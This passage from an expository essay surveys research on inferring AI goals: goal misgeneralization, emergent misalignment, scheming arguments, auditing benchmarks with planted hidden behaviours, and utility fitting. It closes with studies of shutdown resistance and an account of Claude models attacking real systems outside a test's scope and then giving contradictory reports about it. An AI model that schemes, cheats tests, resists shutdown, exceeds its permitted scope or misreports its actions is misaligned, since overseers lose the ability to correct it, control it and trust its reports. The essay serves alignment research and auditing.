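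The goal "reach the wall" would also have fitted the training levels. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent had this goal by building levels with an end wall that it could pass through, and it ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The agent had two trained parts, one that chose moves and one that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. Training had therefore given the two parts different substitutes for the coin, so the system may not have had one simple goal.

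Their other experiments show how hard it is to predict what a network will learn easily. They trained an agent in mazes to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem (89 percent of 102 cases), so colour had mattered more than shape, though neither is obviously simpler. In another maze, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them, including those it had no use for. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to collect keys partly because it could achieve this goal more often than opening chests. A goal can therefore be easy to learn for reasons unrelated to its length.

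In CoinRun, the agent only weakly preferred the easier goal. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. If an agent that merely runs right picks up about half of the misplaced coins by accident, it would miss only about one coin in a hundred during this training, so a small loss was enough to change the agent's behavior substantially. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese near the corner of a maze kept relying on the corner until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large. The strength of the preference varied from task to task, and no measure of simplicity predicted how strong it would be.

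An agent can also learn to pursue the coin. Armstrong and colleagues used their company's algorithm to derive two candidate reward functions from the same training, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end, with the help of unrewarded exploration of the new levels. A person then looked at one picture for each candidate and said which was correct. The agent trained on the chosen reward got the coin on 71.70 percent of levels, compared with 65.42 percent for an agent that pursued both goals without the person's choice.

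### When a narrow lesson spreads

In one case, training seems to favour a broad disposition in language models because it is simpler than a narrow one. Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model (giving it further training) on insecure code led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. In 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

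A model could satisfy this training by giving bad advice on the one subject and behaving well on every other, or by becoming bad in general. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, on measures of efficiency and stability. A defender of parsimony would predict this, because "give harmful advice" is shorter than "give harmful advice about money and good advice about everything else", which adds an exception.

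Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying how fast a model learned during its training on risky financial advice. None of their schedules made the model behave noticeably better on other subjects while fitting the training data equally well. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also found the effect in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, so it is not confined to models that learn by imitating examples.

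It is much less clear whether these models have acquired a simple, general goal. A model with the goal of doing harm should do harm wherever it can, so such a goal would not predict two results that Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They collected 822 prompts that a malicious model could answer harmfully, and measured how far the original model's internal representation of each prompt lay from the average representation of the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model's answers were less harmful when this distance was greater, with an average correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and data. Presenting the same content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into computer code, also reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 percent.

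For comparison, Li and colleagues told models without the harmful fine-tuning to act evil. On average, the harm in their answers had almost no correlation with distance (−0.08), which they take as evidence that fine-tuning does not simply switch on an evil character. But the four models varied widely. Olmo's correlation was −0.66 when it was told to act evil, close to its −0.65 after fine-tuning, while Gemma's was +0.69 when it was told to act evil. This variation makes the contrast with an evil character less well supported than the decline with distance, for which the evidence is good.

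Other results suggest that simplicity is at most part of the explanation. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe advice and compared how often the models gave it on the training subject and on other subjects. After they rescaled both rates, the points for each pair of subjects fell close to a straight line, which was often the same for models from different companies. They also restrained how much training changed the network in two standard ways, by penalising large parameters and by allowing only changes of a simple mathematical form. If training produces general misalignment because it requires a smaller or simpler change, tighter restraints should make the behaviour spread further for a given amount of learning, but the slope of the line hardly changed. This evidence is indirect, since the restraints may not have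 been tight enough to matter.

The slope did change with the part of the network that training could alter. In 48 of 50 comparisons, unsafe advice spread less when Mukherjee and colleagues changed only the last three layers than when they changed only the first three. So developers can get training to produce a narrower lesson by limiting which layers it changes. The choice of layers made little difference for flattery, and models that learned to flatter people about legal questions flattered them about other subjects nearly as often.

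Fine-tuning may sometimes make a model misaligned by weakening a disposition it already had, rather than by giving it a new one. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers made the models more misaligned, but even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment. Good chemistry answers seem unlikely to teach a model a harmful goal, but any further training may weaken earlier safety training.

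Superficial features of the data also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave a model bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. Forty good examples seemed to correct the model, and the second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

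### Simple for the network and simple for us

Armstrong and Mindermann concede that description length depends on the programming language, and these experiments show what that means in practice. For a trained network, the relevant language is what it has already learned. A model that has read many stories about villains may need only a small adjustment to answer like a villain on every subject, but a large one to answer like a villain about money and a kind expert about medicine, even though a person could describe either behavior in a few words.

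This language changes during training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on one task without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before a conversation) can make what it learns later generalize more broadly, even when the later training includes a particular system prompt. The same training examples may therefore have a narrow effect on one model and a broad effect on another. To predict a network's goals from its preference for simplicity, an observer has to know what was simple for that network at that point in its training. Nobody can yet measure this for goals, so observers mostly substitute what seems simple to them.

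### Counting the goals that lead to scheming

The same uncertainty affects a dispute about how likely training is to produce schemers. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training because it expects this to give it power later, which it can use for a goal its developers did not intend. In a 2023 report on the subject, Joe Carlsmith discussed one argument based on the number of such goals and another based on their simplicity.

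*Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out the general form of a counting argument. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we are more likely to get an X. Almost any long-term goal could lead a capable model to scheme, whether the goal is to make paperclips, gain knowledge or preserve the model's present values, because power makes each easier to achieve. Far fewer goals would make it behave well for the sake of behaving well. Carlsmith separated a strict version of the argument, which gives each goal equal weight, from a hazy one, whose conclusion is only that scheming deserves serious consideration when so many goals lead to it, unless something about training rules it out.

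Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. Of the functions that fit the training examples, far more fail on new examples than succeed, yet trained networks routinely succeed. For example, Mingard and colleagues' network did much better on simple functions than a learner that weighted all functions equally would. The strict version of the argument therefore fails, because it assumes equal weights.

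Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and said he relied on the hazy version of the counting argument. His critics answered that there is an equally good hazy argument that networks will memorise their examples and learn nothing general. Defenders of the counting argument think memorisation was once a reasonable worry. Engineers saw networks memorise, changed their methods and saw improvement, but they have had less practice at detecting and preventing schemers.

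A more serious weakness of the comparison with learning is that the usual test for memorisation can't detect scheming. Researchers check whether a network has memorised its examples by testing it on new examples of the same kind. A schemer would pass any such test, because it behaves well whenever it seems to be in training. The CoinRun agent also passed this kind of test, handling new levels well as long as the coin was at the right-hand end. The success of neural networks on familiar kinds of problem is therefore little reassurance about their goals. Belrose and Pope are right that the number of goals is not by itself evidence of scheming, but it doesn't follow that scheming is improbable.

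A sound version of the argument would multiply the number of goals at each level of complexity by the probability of each goal. In Mingard and colleagues' network, the same two quantities for functions almost exactly cancel, because each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions and halves the probability of each one. Before training, the network is therefore about as likely to compute some complex function as some simple one. If its bias toward simple functions were slightly weaker, it would be more likely to compute a complex function, because there are more of them. Nobody knows either quantity for goals, and the number of goals also depends on how finely we divide them.

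According to the argument from simplicity, training could settle on a schemer with a very short goal, because a schemer's goal can be anything, while the goal that developers intend may be complicated, with many conditions about honesty, safety and what users really mean. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) point out in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that people who make this argument usually measure only the goal and leave out the rest of the machinery that produces the behaviour. A schemer has to recognise that it is in training, work out what its developers want, and conclude that doing it serves its own goal. A model that wants what its developers want can skip some of this. But a very capable model may need most of these abilities for other reasons, in which case scheming adds little complexity.

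Suppose that a schemer's goal is 10 bits shorter than the intended goal, that its extra reasoning takes 15 bits, and that 1,000 such goals are available. If each extra bit halves a model's probability, each schemer is 32 times less probable than the intended model, but together the schemers are about 31 times more probable. Nobody has measured how many bits the extra reasoning takes, and if it takes 25 instead of 15, the intended model is about 33 times more probable than all the schemers combined.

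The two arguments also weaken each other. Only a few goals are very short, so most of the vast number of goals in the counting argument are long. Someone who relies on a schemer's goal being short has to exclude most of those goals from the count.

### Motives that earn the same reward

Mallen and Shlegeris try to combine these considerations. In their model, training strengthens whatever internal patterns lead to the behaviour it selects. Their example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for getting good grades from a second model that reviews its work. Three kinds of motive could make the agent do as well as possible.

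| Motive | Why it does well in training | What it may do after release | What favours it apart from reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| To score highly, or to be selected | This is what it wants | Go on doing whatever gets rewarded or selected | One general motive covers every task |
| A long-term goal that needs power (scheming) | Good scores get it released | Try to gain power | One general motive covers every task, and there are many such goals |
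| A patchwork of narrower motives | Each one suits some of the tasks | Depends on the patchwork; possibly much the same as in training | Quick to act on, with no need to reason about training |

All three earn the maximum reward, so reward alone does not favour any of them. Simplicity favours a single motive that works everywhere, counting arguments favour scheming, and speed favours the patchwork. Mallen and Shlegeris do not say how much weight each consideration should get. They expect a patchwork to become less likely when a model meets many new kinds of task, since a general motive already covers them, but they think it could persist if developers use only a few ways to score the model. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* gives a similar range of possibilities for an imagined future system, from a desire to score highly to a desire for knowledge, power or resources.

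The motive that developers intend may not be among those that get the most reward. If the tests used to grade code contain mistakes, an agent that writes correct code gets less reward than one that writes whatever passes. Training then pushes against the intended motive, however simple it is. Mallen and Shlegeris do not conclude that this motive will disappear, because training rarely optimises any behaviour fully.

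Developers also test models before releasing them, and this affects which motives released models have. They might offer a model a high reward for doing something plainly harmful and see whether it accepts. A model that wants reward would accept and reveal its motive, while a schemer has reason to refuse so that its developers will release it. Testing could therefore remove reward-seeking models but leave schemers, which are worse, unless developers can recognise them.

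Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge limits to their model. A system's motives may depend on the order in which it learned things. For example, if training punishes one kind of cheating early, the system may never try a subtler kind that would have been rewarded. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post from May 2026, adds that the model leaves out what a system may come to want by reflecting on its own motives, and that this could matter most. Mallen and Shlegeris also treat "motivations" only as summaries of behaviour, and note that some collection of motives will fit any system, as Armstrong and Mindermann's rule-following pair does.

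### Why a rewarded act is weak evidence

This work implies that an observer can learn little about which motive an AI system has by seeing it do what training rewards, because every motive that survives training has to produce those acts. Biologists face the same difficulty with blind cave fish. When selection favours losing eyes, the fish's blindness is weak evidence about whether their ancestor was blind.

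Suppose an agent keeps a company's accounts and, without special training, would admit 90 percent of its mistakes if it cared about honesty but 30 percent if it cared only about approval. Ten admissions in a row are then about 59,000 times as probable if the agent cares about honesty. Now suppose the developers reward admissions until those rates rise to 99 and 98 percent. The same ten admissions are then only 1.1 times as probable if the agent cares about honesty. They are good evidence that the training worked, but almost no evidence of why the agent complies. Simplicity does not help much either, because "be honest" and "win approval" are about equally short.

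Bad behaviour is just as ambiguous when training rewards it. Some models cheat on programming tasks, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The follow-up post says people often wrongly assume that this behaviour reveals its motive. The model may want reward, want to look successful, have a long-term goal that good scores would serve, or have picked up a habit that applies only to tests. A more capable model that wanted reward might look for new ways to get it, including some its developers had never thought of, while one with a habit about tests probably would not.

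An observer learns more from acts that training did not reward. If the accounting agent admits a mistake when doing so loses it approval, a wish for approval explains the admission badly. An observer can also learn from a model's failure to do something that training would have rewarded, but a model that has never cheated may either have a motive against cheating or not yet have come across a way to do it. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models never happened to try some kinds of cheating that training would have rewarded, and that this is probably the only reason they finish training without them.

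## Whether goals fitted to past behaviour predict new behaviour

Several motives could have earned a system the same reward in training, so an observer may prefer to judge a proposed goal by how well it predicts new behaviour. Simpler goals are supposed to predict better, but Akaike's criterion supports this only when the new data come from the same process as the old. Predictions about a changed environment therefore need separate evidence.

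### What stays open when the goal is known

Bellot and colleagues ask how well an observer could predict an agent's behaviour in a changed environment under favourable conditions. They assume that the observer knows the agent's goal, that the agent always picks the act it expects to serve that goal best, and that the agent is right about what each act does in the environment where it learned. Even then, the agent's behaviour in that environment only partly determines what it will do after the environment changes.

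Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, so that as many patients as possible do well. Patients fall into five equally common types, which the records do not distinguish. The AI must then treat people who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. The table shows two sets of beliefs the AI could have about these people.

| Patient type | Good blood pressure without the drug | Treatment that works without the drug | With the drug, first set of beliefs | With the drug, second set of beliefs |
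|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | No | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | No | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | Yes | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | No | Neither | B only | A only |
| Share who do well | | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

Both sets of beliefs fit all the records from before the drug, and both lead the AI to prescribe B in that period. Once patients take the drug, an AI with the first set will keep prescribing B, and an AI with the second will switch to A. The two AIs have the same reward function and differ only in their planners, so a preference for simple goals cannot help the observer choose between them.

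An observer can rule out a treatment only if another one would look better to the AI on every set of beliefs that fits the records. Patients of types 1 and 4 already had good blood pressure, so the records show how they respond, but nobody has seen the other three types with good blood pressure. B might help as few as 40 percent of patients overall, if it works for none of those three types, and A could help as many as 80 percent, if it works for all three. The observer therefore cannot rule out A or, by the same reasoning, B.

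The answer would be different if good blood pressure had been more common. Suppose B still works for everyone with good blood pressure and A works for half of them. The observer can then rule out A if more than two thirds of the original patients have good blood pressure, because the unknown cases are too few to reverse the result.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that watching a competent agent in several environments narrows the range of possible predictions. But if the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed, and the observer has no information about how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision. Prediction is even harder when the goal is uncertain. In the example, an AI with the known goal could rate B at most 40 percentage points worse than A. If the AI instead pursues its own measure of health, which is good in at least 90 percent of the cases where the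 doctors' measure is good, the bound widens to 64 points. If nothing connects the two measures, it widens to 100 points, and the records don't help predict the AI's choice.

### Recovering a reward that researchers chose

Researchers can test IRL on language models by training a model with a known reward and then trying to recover that reward. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did this with two small models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each model to write less toxic text, using a toxicity-detection program to supply the reward. They then looked for a reward function that scored non-toxic text well above toxic text, an aim similar to Ng and Russell's preference for wide margins. Each candidate reward was a weighted sum of the numbers in the original model's internal representation of a text.

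The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5 percent for the larger. Training a fresh copy of the smaller model on its recovered reward reduced toxic output on a standard set of prompts from 12.4 to 6.2 percent. Training on the original reward reduced it to 6.7 percent.

One reason to discount the accuracy figures is that the recovered reward was more accurate for the larger model, which the original training had hardly changed. That model's toxic output had fallen only from 23.7 to 22.2 percent. Joselowitz and colleagues fitted their rewards with 1,500 sentences, half of them toxic, so some of the accuracy may come from those sentences rather than from any goal the model had learned. They also found eight rewards that performed about equally well but differed in emphasis, with some mainly penalising toxic text and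 others mainly rewarding harmless text. All the candidates had the same form and number of weights, so we cannot tell from the study whether a simpler reward would have predicted better.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They collect answers to the same prompts from a model before and after training, and assume that the trained model prefers its own answers. Guessing would identify the trained model's answer in 50 percent of pairs. For toxicity, the inferred reward did so in 75 percent of pairs for a model with one billion parameters and 77 percent for one with eight billion. For helpfulness, the figure was about 73 percent for both.

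Fitting the reward in five successive rounds instead of one barely changed this score (75.2 versus 76.0 percent). But when Bou and colleagues trained new models on the inferred rewards, the reward from the first of the five rounds produced a model that avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward did, and the text stayed fluent. A reward that ranks existing answers fairly well can therefore still produce very different behaviour when a system is trained on it.

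The distribution also became much narrower over the five rounds, which Bou and colleagues take as a sign that ambiguity was disappearing. But narrowing alone does not show that the answer is right. After 10,000 choices, the warehouse observer who wrongly assumed a single error rate would have a narrow distribution around a wrong answer. It is more useful that the method becomes less certain about unfamiliar text. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, this uncertainty separated the altered cases from normal ones far better than a toxicity detector, which did little better than chance. An auditor could use this uncertainty to decide when not to trust a fitted goal.

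Both methods used the models' internal representations of text as well as their behaviour, and both started from examples of what the training was meant to encourage and discourage. Someone observing a finished product usually has access to neither the representations nor the examples. The prior in *The Alignment Auditor* favours small weights, which is a mild form of parsimony. Bou and colleagues did not compare it with a prior that favours anything else, so their results do not show whether it helped.

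### Finding a planted behaviour

A real auditor may not know whether to look for toxicity, disloyalty or something nobody has thought of. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. They planted some behaviours with example conversations and others with 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour, an approach inspired by Marks and colleagues (2025). They then trained all the models not to confess.

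The auditor was an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each target at length and then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a run as successful if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having a helper model write many pieces of raw text for the target to continue. The target's continuations are still evidence from behaviour, although few users of a commercial chatbot can prompt it this way.

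Access to the target's internal activity helped the auditor less than one might expect. Tools that read or changed this activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent when the researchers had trained the behaviour into the target with documents and used the weaker of their two methods for preventing confessions. The tools made almost no difference for models trained on example conversations. One tool meant to make the target more honest lowered the overall rate to 22.3 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence, but the auditor did not use them enough, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to form the right hypothesis from it.

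The auditor's findings also depended on the situations it saw. From its own conversations, it identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it could also read summaries of longer test conversations staged by another program, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the tendency to defer in 41.

Sheshadri and colleagues did not record whether simple guesses were right more often than complicated ones, so we cannot use the benchmark to judge whether parsimony would have helped. Parsimony is also meant to help an auditor choose between explanations, and an auditor with ten guesses does not have to choose. An owner deciding whether to keep using a system must act on one explanation, or at least estimate how probable each one is. Several of the planted behaviours, such as inventing citations, are also habits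 that a system can have without having a goal.

### One utility function for many choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) listed 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models which outcome they would prefer in many different pairs. They tried to explain each model's answers with a simple goal, represented by a single utility function that assigns every outcome a number for how much the model values it.

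Because models sometimes change their answers, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability of preferring x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the model should prefer x about 69 percent of the time. A utility function of this kind needs 1,000 numbers to cover almost 125,000 possible pairs, so it is a large compression of the model's choices.

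Mazeika and colleagues found that utility functions fitted to a model's choices predicted its unseen choices better for more capable models. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1 percent for the largest models. The team also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility just over 60 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that AI systems have value systems in a meaningful sense, and reported some disturbing values. For example, the utilities fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

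A single utility function evidently predicts many of these choices. But this comparison does not show that the single function was the best predictor, because it was between models, not between simple and complicated accounts of the same model.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the idea more severely by changing the outcomes. They took 100 of the original statements and wrote six variations of each, three that reduced whatever made the outcome attractive or unattractive and three that increased it. They compared all seven versions with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent values should choose a more attractive version at least as often as a less attractive one.

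On average, the models followed this order throughout in only 59.5 percent of cases, although they ranked the versions correctly 97.3 percent of the time when comparing them directly. The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. A simple upward trend still predicted choices well. Given one case in which the model picked the varied statement and one in which it did not, the fitted trend gave the first a higher probability 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 66.4 percent when the researchers shuffled the order of the versions. Ajayi and colleagues found a goal-like pattern that predicts choices well on average but often gets the fine ordering wrong.

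In these tests, larger models were not consistently more coherent. Without reasoning, the three sizes of GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest, kept to the order in 25, 54 and 41 percent of cases. With reasoning, they did so in 58, 74 and 59 percent. Failures were most common on religion and personal freedom, subjects on which the models' training texts disagree. Purely random failures should have been spread more evenly across subjects.

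One explanation for such a pattern is that a model has several rankings and uses different ones at different times. Suppose it ranks three outcomes as x, y, z a third of the time, as y, z, x another third, and as z, x, y the rest. It will then prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, each two thirds of the time. The three rankings predict these results exactly, but the formula above cannot produce the cycle, because it gives a probability above one half only to the outcome with the higher average.

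*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this idea on models' repeated choices. A single ordering, the simpler account of a model's goals, predicted preferences less well than several orderings did. Earlier researchers had mostly treated cycles in preferences as a fault to correct, much as an observer might attribute every exception to error.

Something similar happens when models judge what another person wants. If a model thinks someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also think they would pay $10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found that these judgements do not fit any single utility function. Their result concerns models' estimates of people's preferences, not the models' own goals, but it is a warning for anyone who builds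 an assistant on such estimates.

### From stated choices to conduct

All these utility functions were fitted to answers about hypothetical outcomes. If a model's goals include those outcomes, it should also work for them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models and four subjects (religions, animals, countries and policies). The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of unseen choices. But in the behavioural experiments that followed, the prospect of high-utility outcomes did not act as an incentive.

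The utility function therefore predicted further choices of the same kind very well, but predicted the models' behaviour poorly. The experiment did not fit a more complicated goal, so it does not show that one would have done better. The models may also have doubted that the promised consequences were real, in which case their indifference would be weak evidence of what they value.

Other evidence suggests that preferences do sometimes affect what models do. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task led to a donation, how long models kept working on it depended on who would receive the money. Both findings could hold if some preferences influence a model's work and others influence only its answers, but an observer would need to know in advance which preferences influence its work.

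*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much models cared about a partner's payoff and about the environment, first from standard one-off choices and then from their play in strategic games. The one-off choices implied more concern for both. Estimated concern for the environment was high in every model in the one-off choices and substantially lower in the games. An observer who fitted a goal to the one-off choices would have expected more generous play. But a player's moves also depend on what it expects the other player to do and on how well it plans, so these factors could explain part of the difference.

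### Judging an agent by what it can do and what it believes

A fitted goal can seem to predict behaviour poorly because the agent lacks the ability to pursue it. Two agents might each finish 60 percent of their tasks, although one could finish 90 percent with full effort and the other is already doing its best. The measure proposed by Everitt and colleagues in 2025 would distinguish them. According to Arghal and colleagues, Everitt's team showed that goal-directedness in language models is distinct from performance and generalises across tasks. This is some reason to expect that an agent that pursued one assigned goal half-heartedly would do the same with another. The finding does not test parsimony, because the measure starts from a goal the researchers specified.

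Arghal and colleagues also considered whether mistaken beliefs could explain their maze agent's errors. They recovered a rough map of the maze from the agent's internal activity, then worked out the best move at each step if that map were correct. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were the right moves on the recovered map. Many apparent exceptions to the goal might therefore be sensible moves by an agent that was wrong about where things were.

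Some mistaken moves would fit the map by luck, which makes that figure less impressive. In an open maze, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal square. In the most closed mazes, where luck helps less, the figure was 37.4 percent. Arghal and colleagues also could not reliably change the agent's moves by altering its internal activity in a single layer, so they have not established that the map they recovered guides the agent.

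The simpler account predicted more of the agent's moves. Averaged over the five maze sizes, 86.9 percent of moves were best on the real map and 82.5 percent were best on the recovered one. The recovered map predicted more moves than the real one when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal square. But every extra position gives a move another chance to count as correct, and the comparison did not penalise this flexibility. Both accounts give the agent the same goal, so the simplicity at issue here is that of its supposed beliefs.

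The goal carried over well to some new situations. Rotating or mirroring the maze, or swapping the start and goal squares, made no significant difference to the agent's performance. The goal carried over less well to mazes with a useless key. Adding a weak second goal of collecting keys would have given better predictions there, although Arghal and colleagues did not fit such a model. An observer who had watched only mazes without keys would have had no reason to include this second goal, because it would not have changed any prediction in those mazes.

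## How experiments separate two goals that fit equally well

Arghal and colleagues had to add a key to the maze to learn that their agent would go after a useless one. An experiment like this puts a system in a situation where two explanations of its past behaviour predict different acts, so it provides evidence that a preference for simplicity cannot. Moving the charger would be such an experiment for the warehouse robot. These experiments are often easier with language models, because researchers can return a model to the same point many times and change one sentence of its input.

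### Models that resisted shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while working through a list of maths problems. OpenAI's o3 sometimes did this even when told to allow the shutdown. Many people saw this as self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025) suggested that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and that it was unclear which took priority.

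Morgan's canon would favour confusion about priorities as the explanation, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not have to rely on the canon. When they told the models they tested that the shutdown took priority over any unfinished problems, the models stopped resisting. We would expect this result if the models had been confused, but not if they had a strong wish to survive, unless they also had some reason to hide it.

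The more often a self-preserving model would still have resisted, the more strongly a lack of resistance counts against self-preservation. If it would have resisted in 5 percent of runs, the chance of seeing no resistance in 100 runs is about 0.6 percent, so seeing none would be strong evidence. If it would have resisted only once in 1,000 runs, the chance is about 90 percent, so seeing none would be almost no evidence.

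Palisade's researchers later tested a wider range of models in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025). Resistance depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was, but some models interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to, so ambiguity does not explain every case. These cases do not establish that the models had a goal of surviving, because a model whose goal was to finish its problems would also resist. An experiment could separate the two goals by announcing the shutdown after the last problem, when a model whose only goal was to finish would have no reason to resist.

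### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible.

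Anthropic's first explanation was that the models were doing their task and believed the real systems were part of the simulation. This explanation is simple because it requires only one goal, which the test supplied, and one mistaken belief. It also matches what some of the models wrote in their chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it acts. In September Anthropic withdrew the explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

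The most serious incident involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. A rival explanation of its behaviour is that it pursued the task without caring much whether its targets were real. The model has the same task under both explanations, and both fit the original run, in which it nearly always described its surroundings as simulated. But they predict different behaviour if the model has good reason to think the targets are real.

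Anthropic tested this by restarting the model from chosen points in the run, editing what it had just seen, and letting it continue. One of these points came just before the model committed to a harmful plan. When the researchers added signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. The share in which the model acted against the original targets stayed at about 45 percent, so it must have done both in at least about a third of the reruns.

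If an honest belief in the simulation had been the model's only reason for going ahead, it should have acted less often once that belief weakened, but it did not. Complete indifference to whether the host was real does not fit the results either. When Anthropic inserted a flat statement that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative. Apparently the model would stop if it was certain that the host was real, but not if it thought this was only probable.

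The model may have stopped because it cared about the people it would harm, or because it inferred that a real system was outside the exercise and wanted to follow the rules. Researchers could separate these motives by independently varying whether a system is real and whether the exercise permits the model to attack it. A model that cares only about permission should attack a real system if the rules allow it and leave a simulated one alone if they do not.

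Another set of reruns added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90 percent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when it had taken three turns since. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action largely because it has already begun. An explanation that mentions only the model's goal and its belief about the simulation would leave out this possibility.

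### Whether the model could recognise the evidence

The model might have continued because it was bad at telling a real system from a simulated one. To test this, Anthropic showed each output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly judged only three outputs, about 1 percent, that way. It had treated 72 percent as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

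The model could therefore recognise the signs. But the comparison is a little unfair, because the copies were asked a direct question, while the original model had been told that it had no internet access. Suppose that instruction made a simulation 99 times as probable as the real internet, and each output was twice as probable on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven outputs would then have shifted the odds by a factor of 128, making the real internet slightly more probable than a simulation.

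The run produced far more than seven outputs, but they were not independent. A good enough replica of the internet would explain all of them, just as one employer's giving scheme could explain everything suspicious about the donor. A second model, which Anthropic calls its internal research model, reached this conclusion in another of the incidents. So Anthropic's comparison shows that Mythos 5 could interpret each sign on its own, but showing that its overall conclusion was biased requires other evidence.

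Some of that evidence comes from Anthropic pausing the record of the run at many points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to the harmful plan, it acknowledged this in up to 88 percent of answers. The figure had dropped to about 15 percent by its 250th action and was close to zero when it carried out the plan. Later, after software had replaced the long record with a summary for the second time, the figure jumped to about 40 percent. The answers seem to depend heavily on the text in front of the model, so they are a poor guide to any settled belief.

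The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note, in 27 percent of answers rather than the usual 13 percent. When it admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it lowered or stopped its activity in only 7 percent of cases. In 56 percent, it switched to saying it was certain that everything was simulated. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which one, or whether the model knew.

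### Reading the model's internal activity

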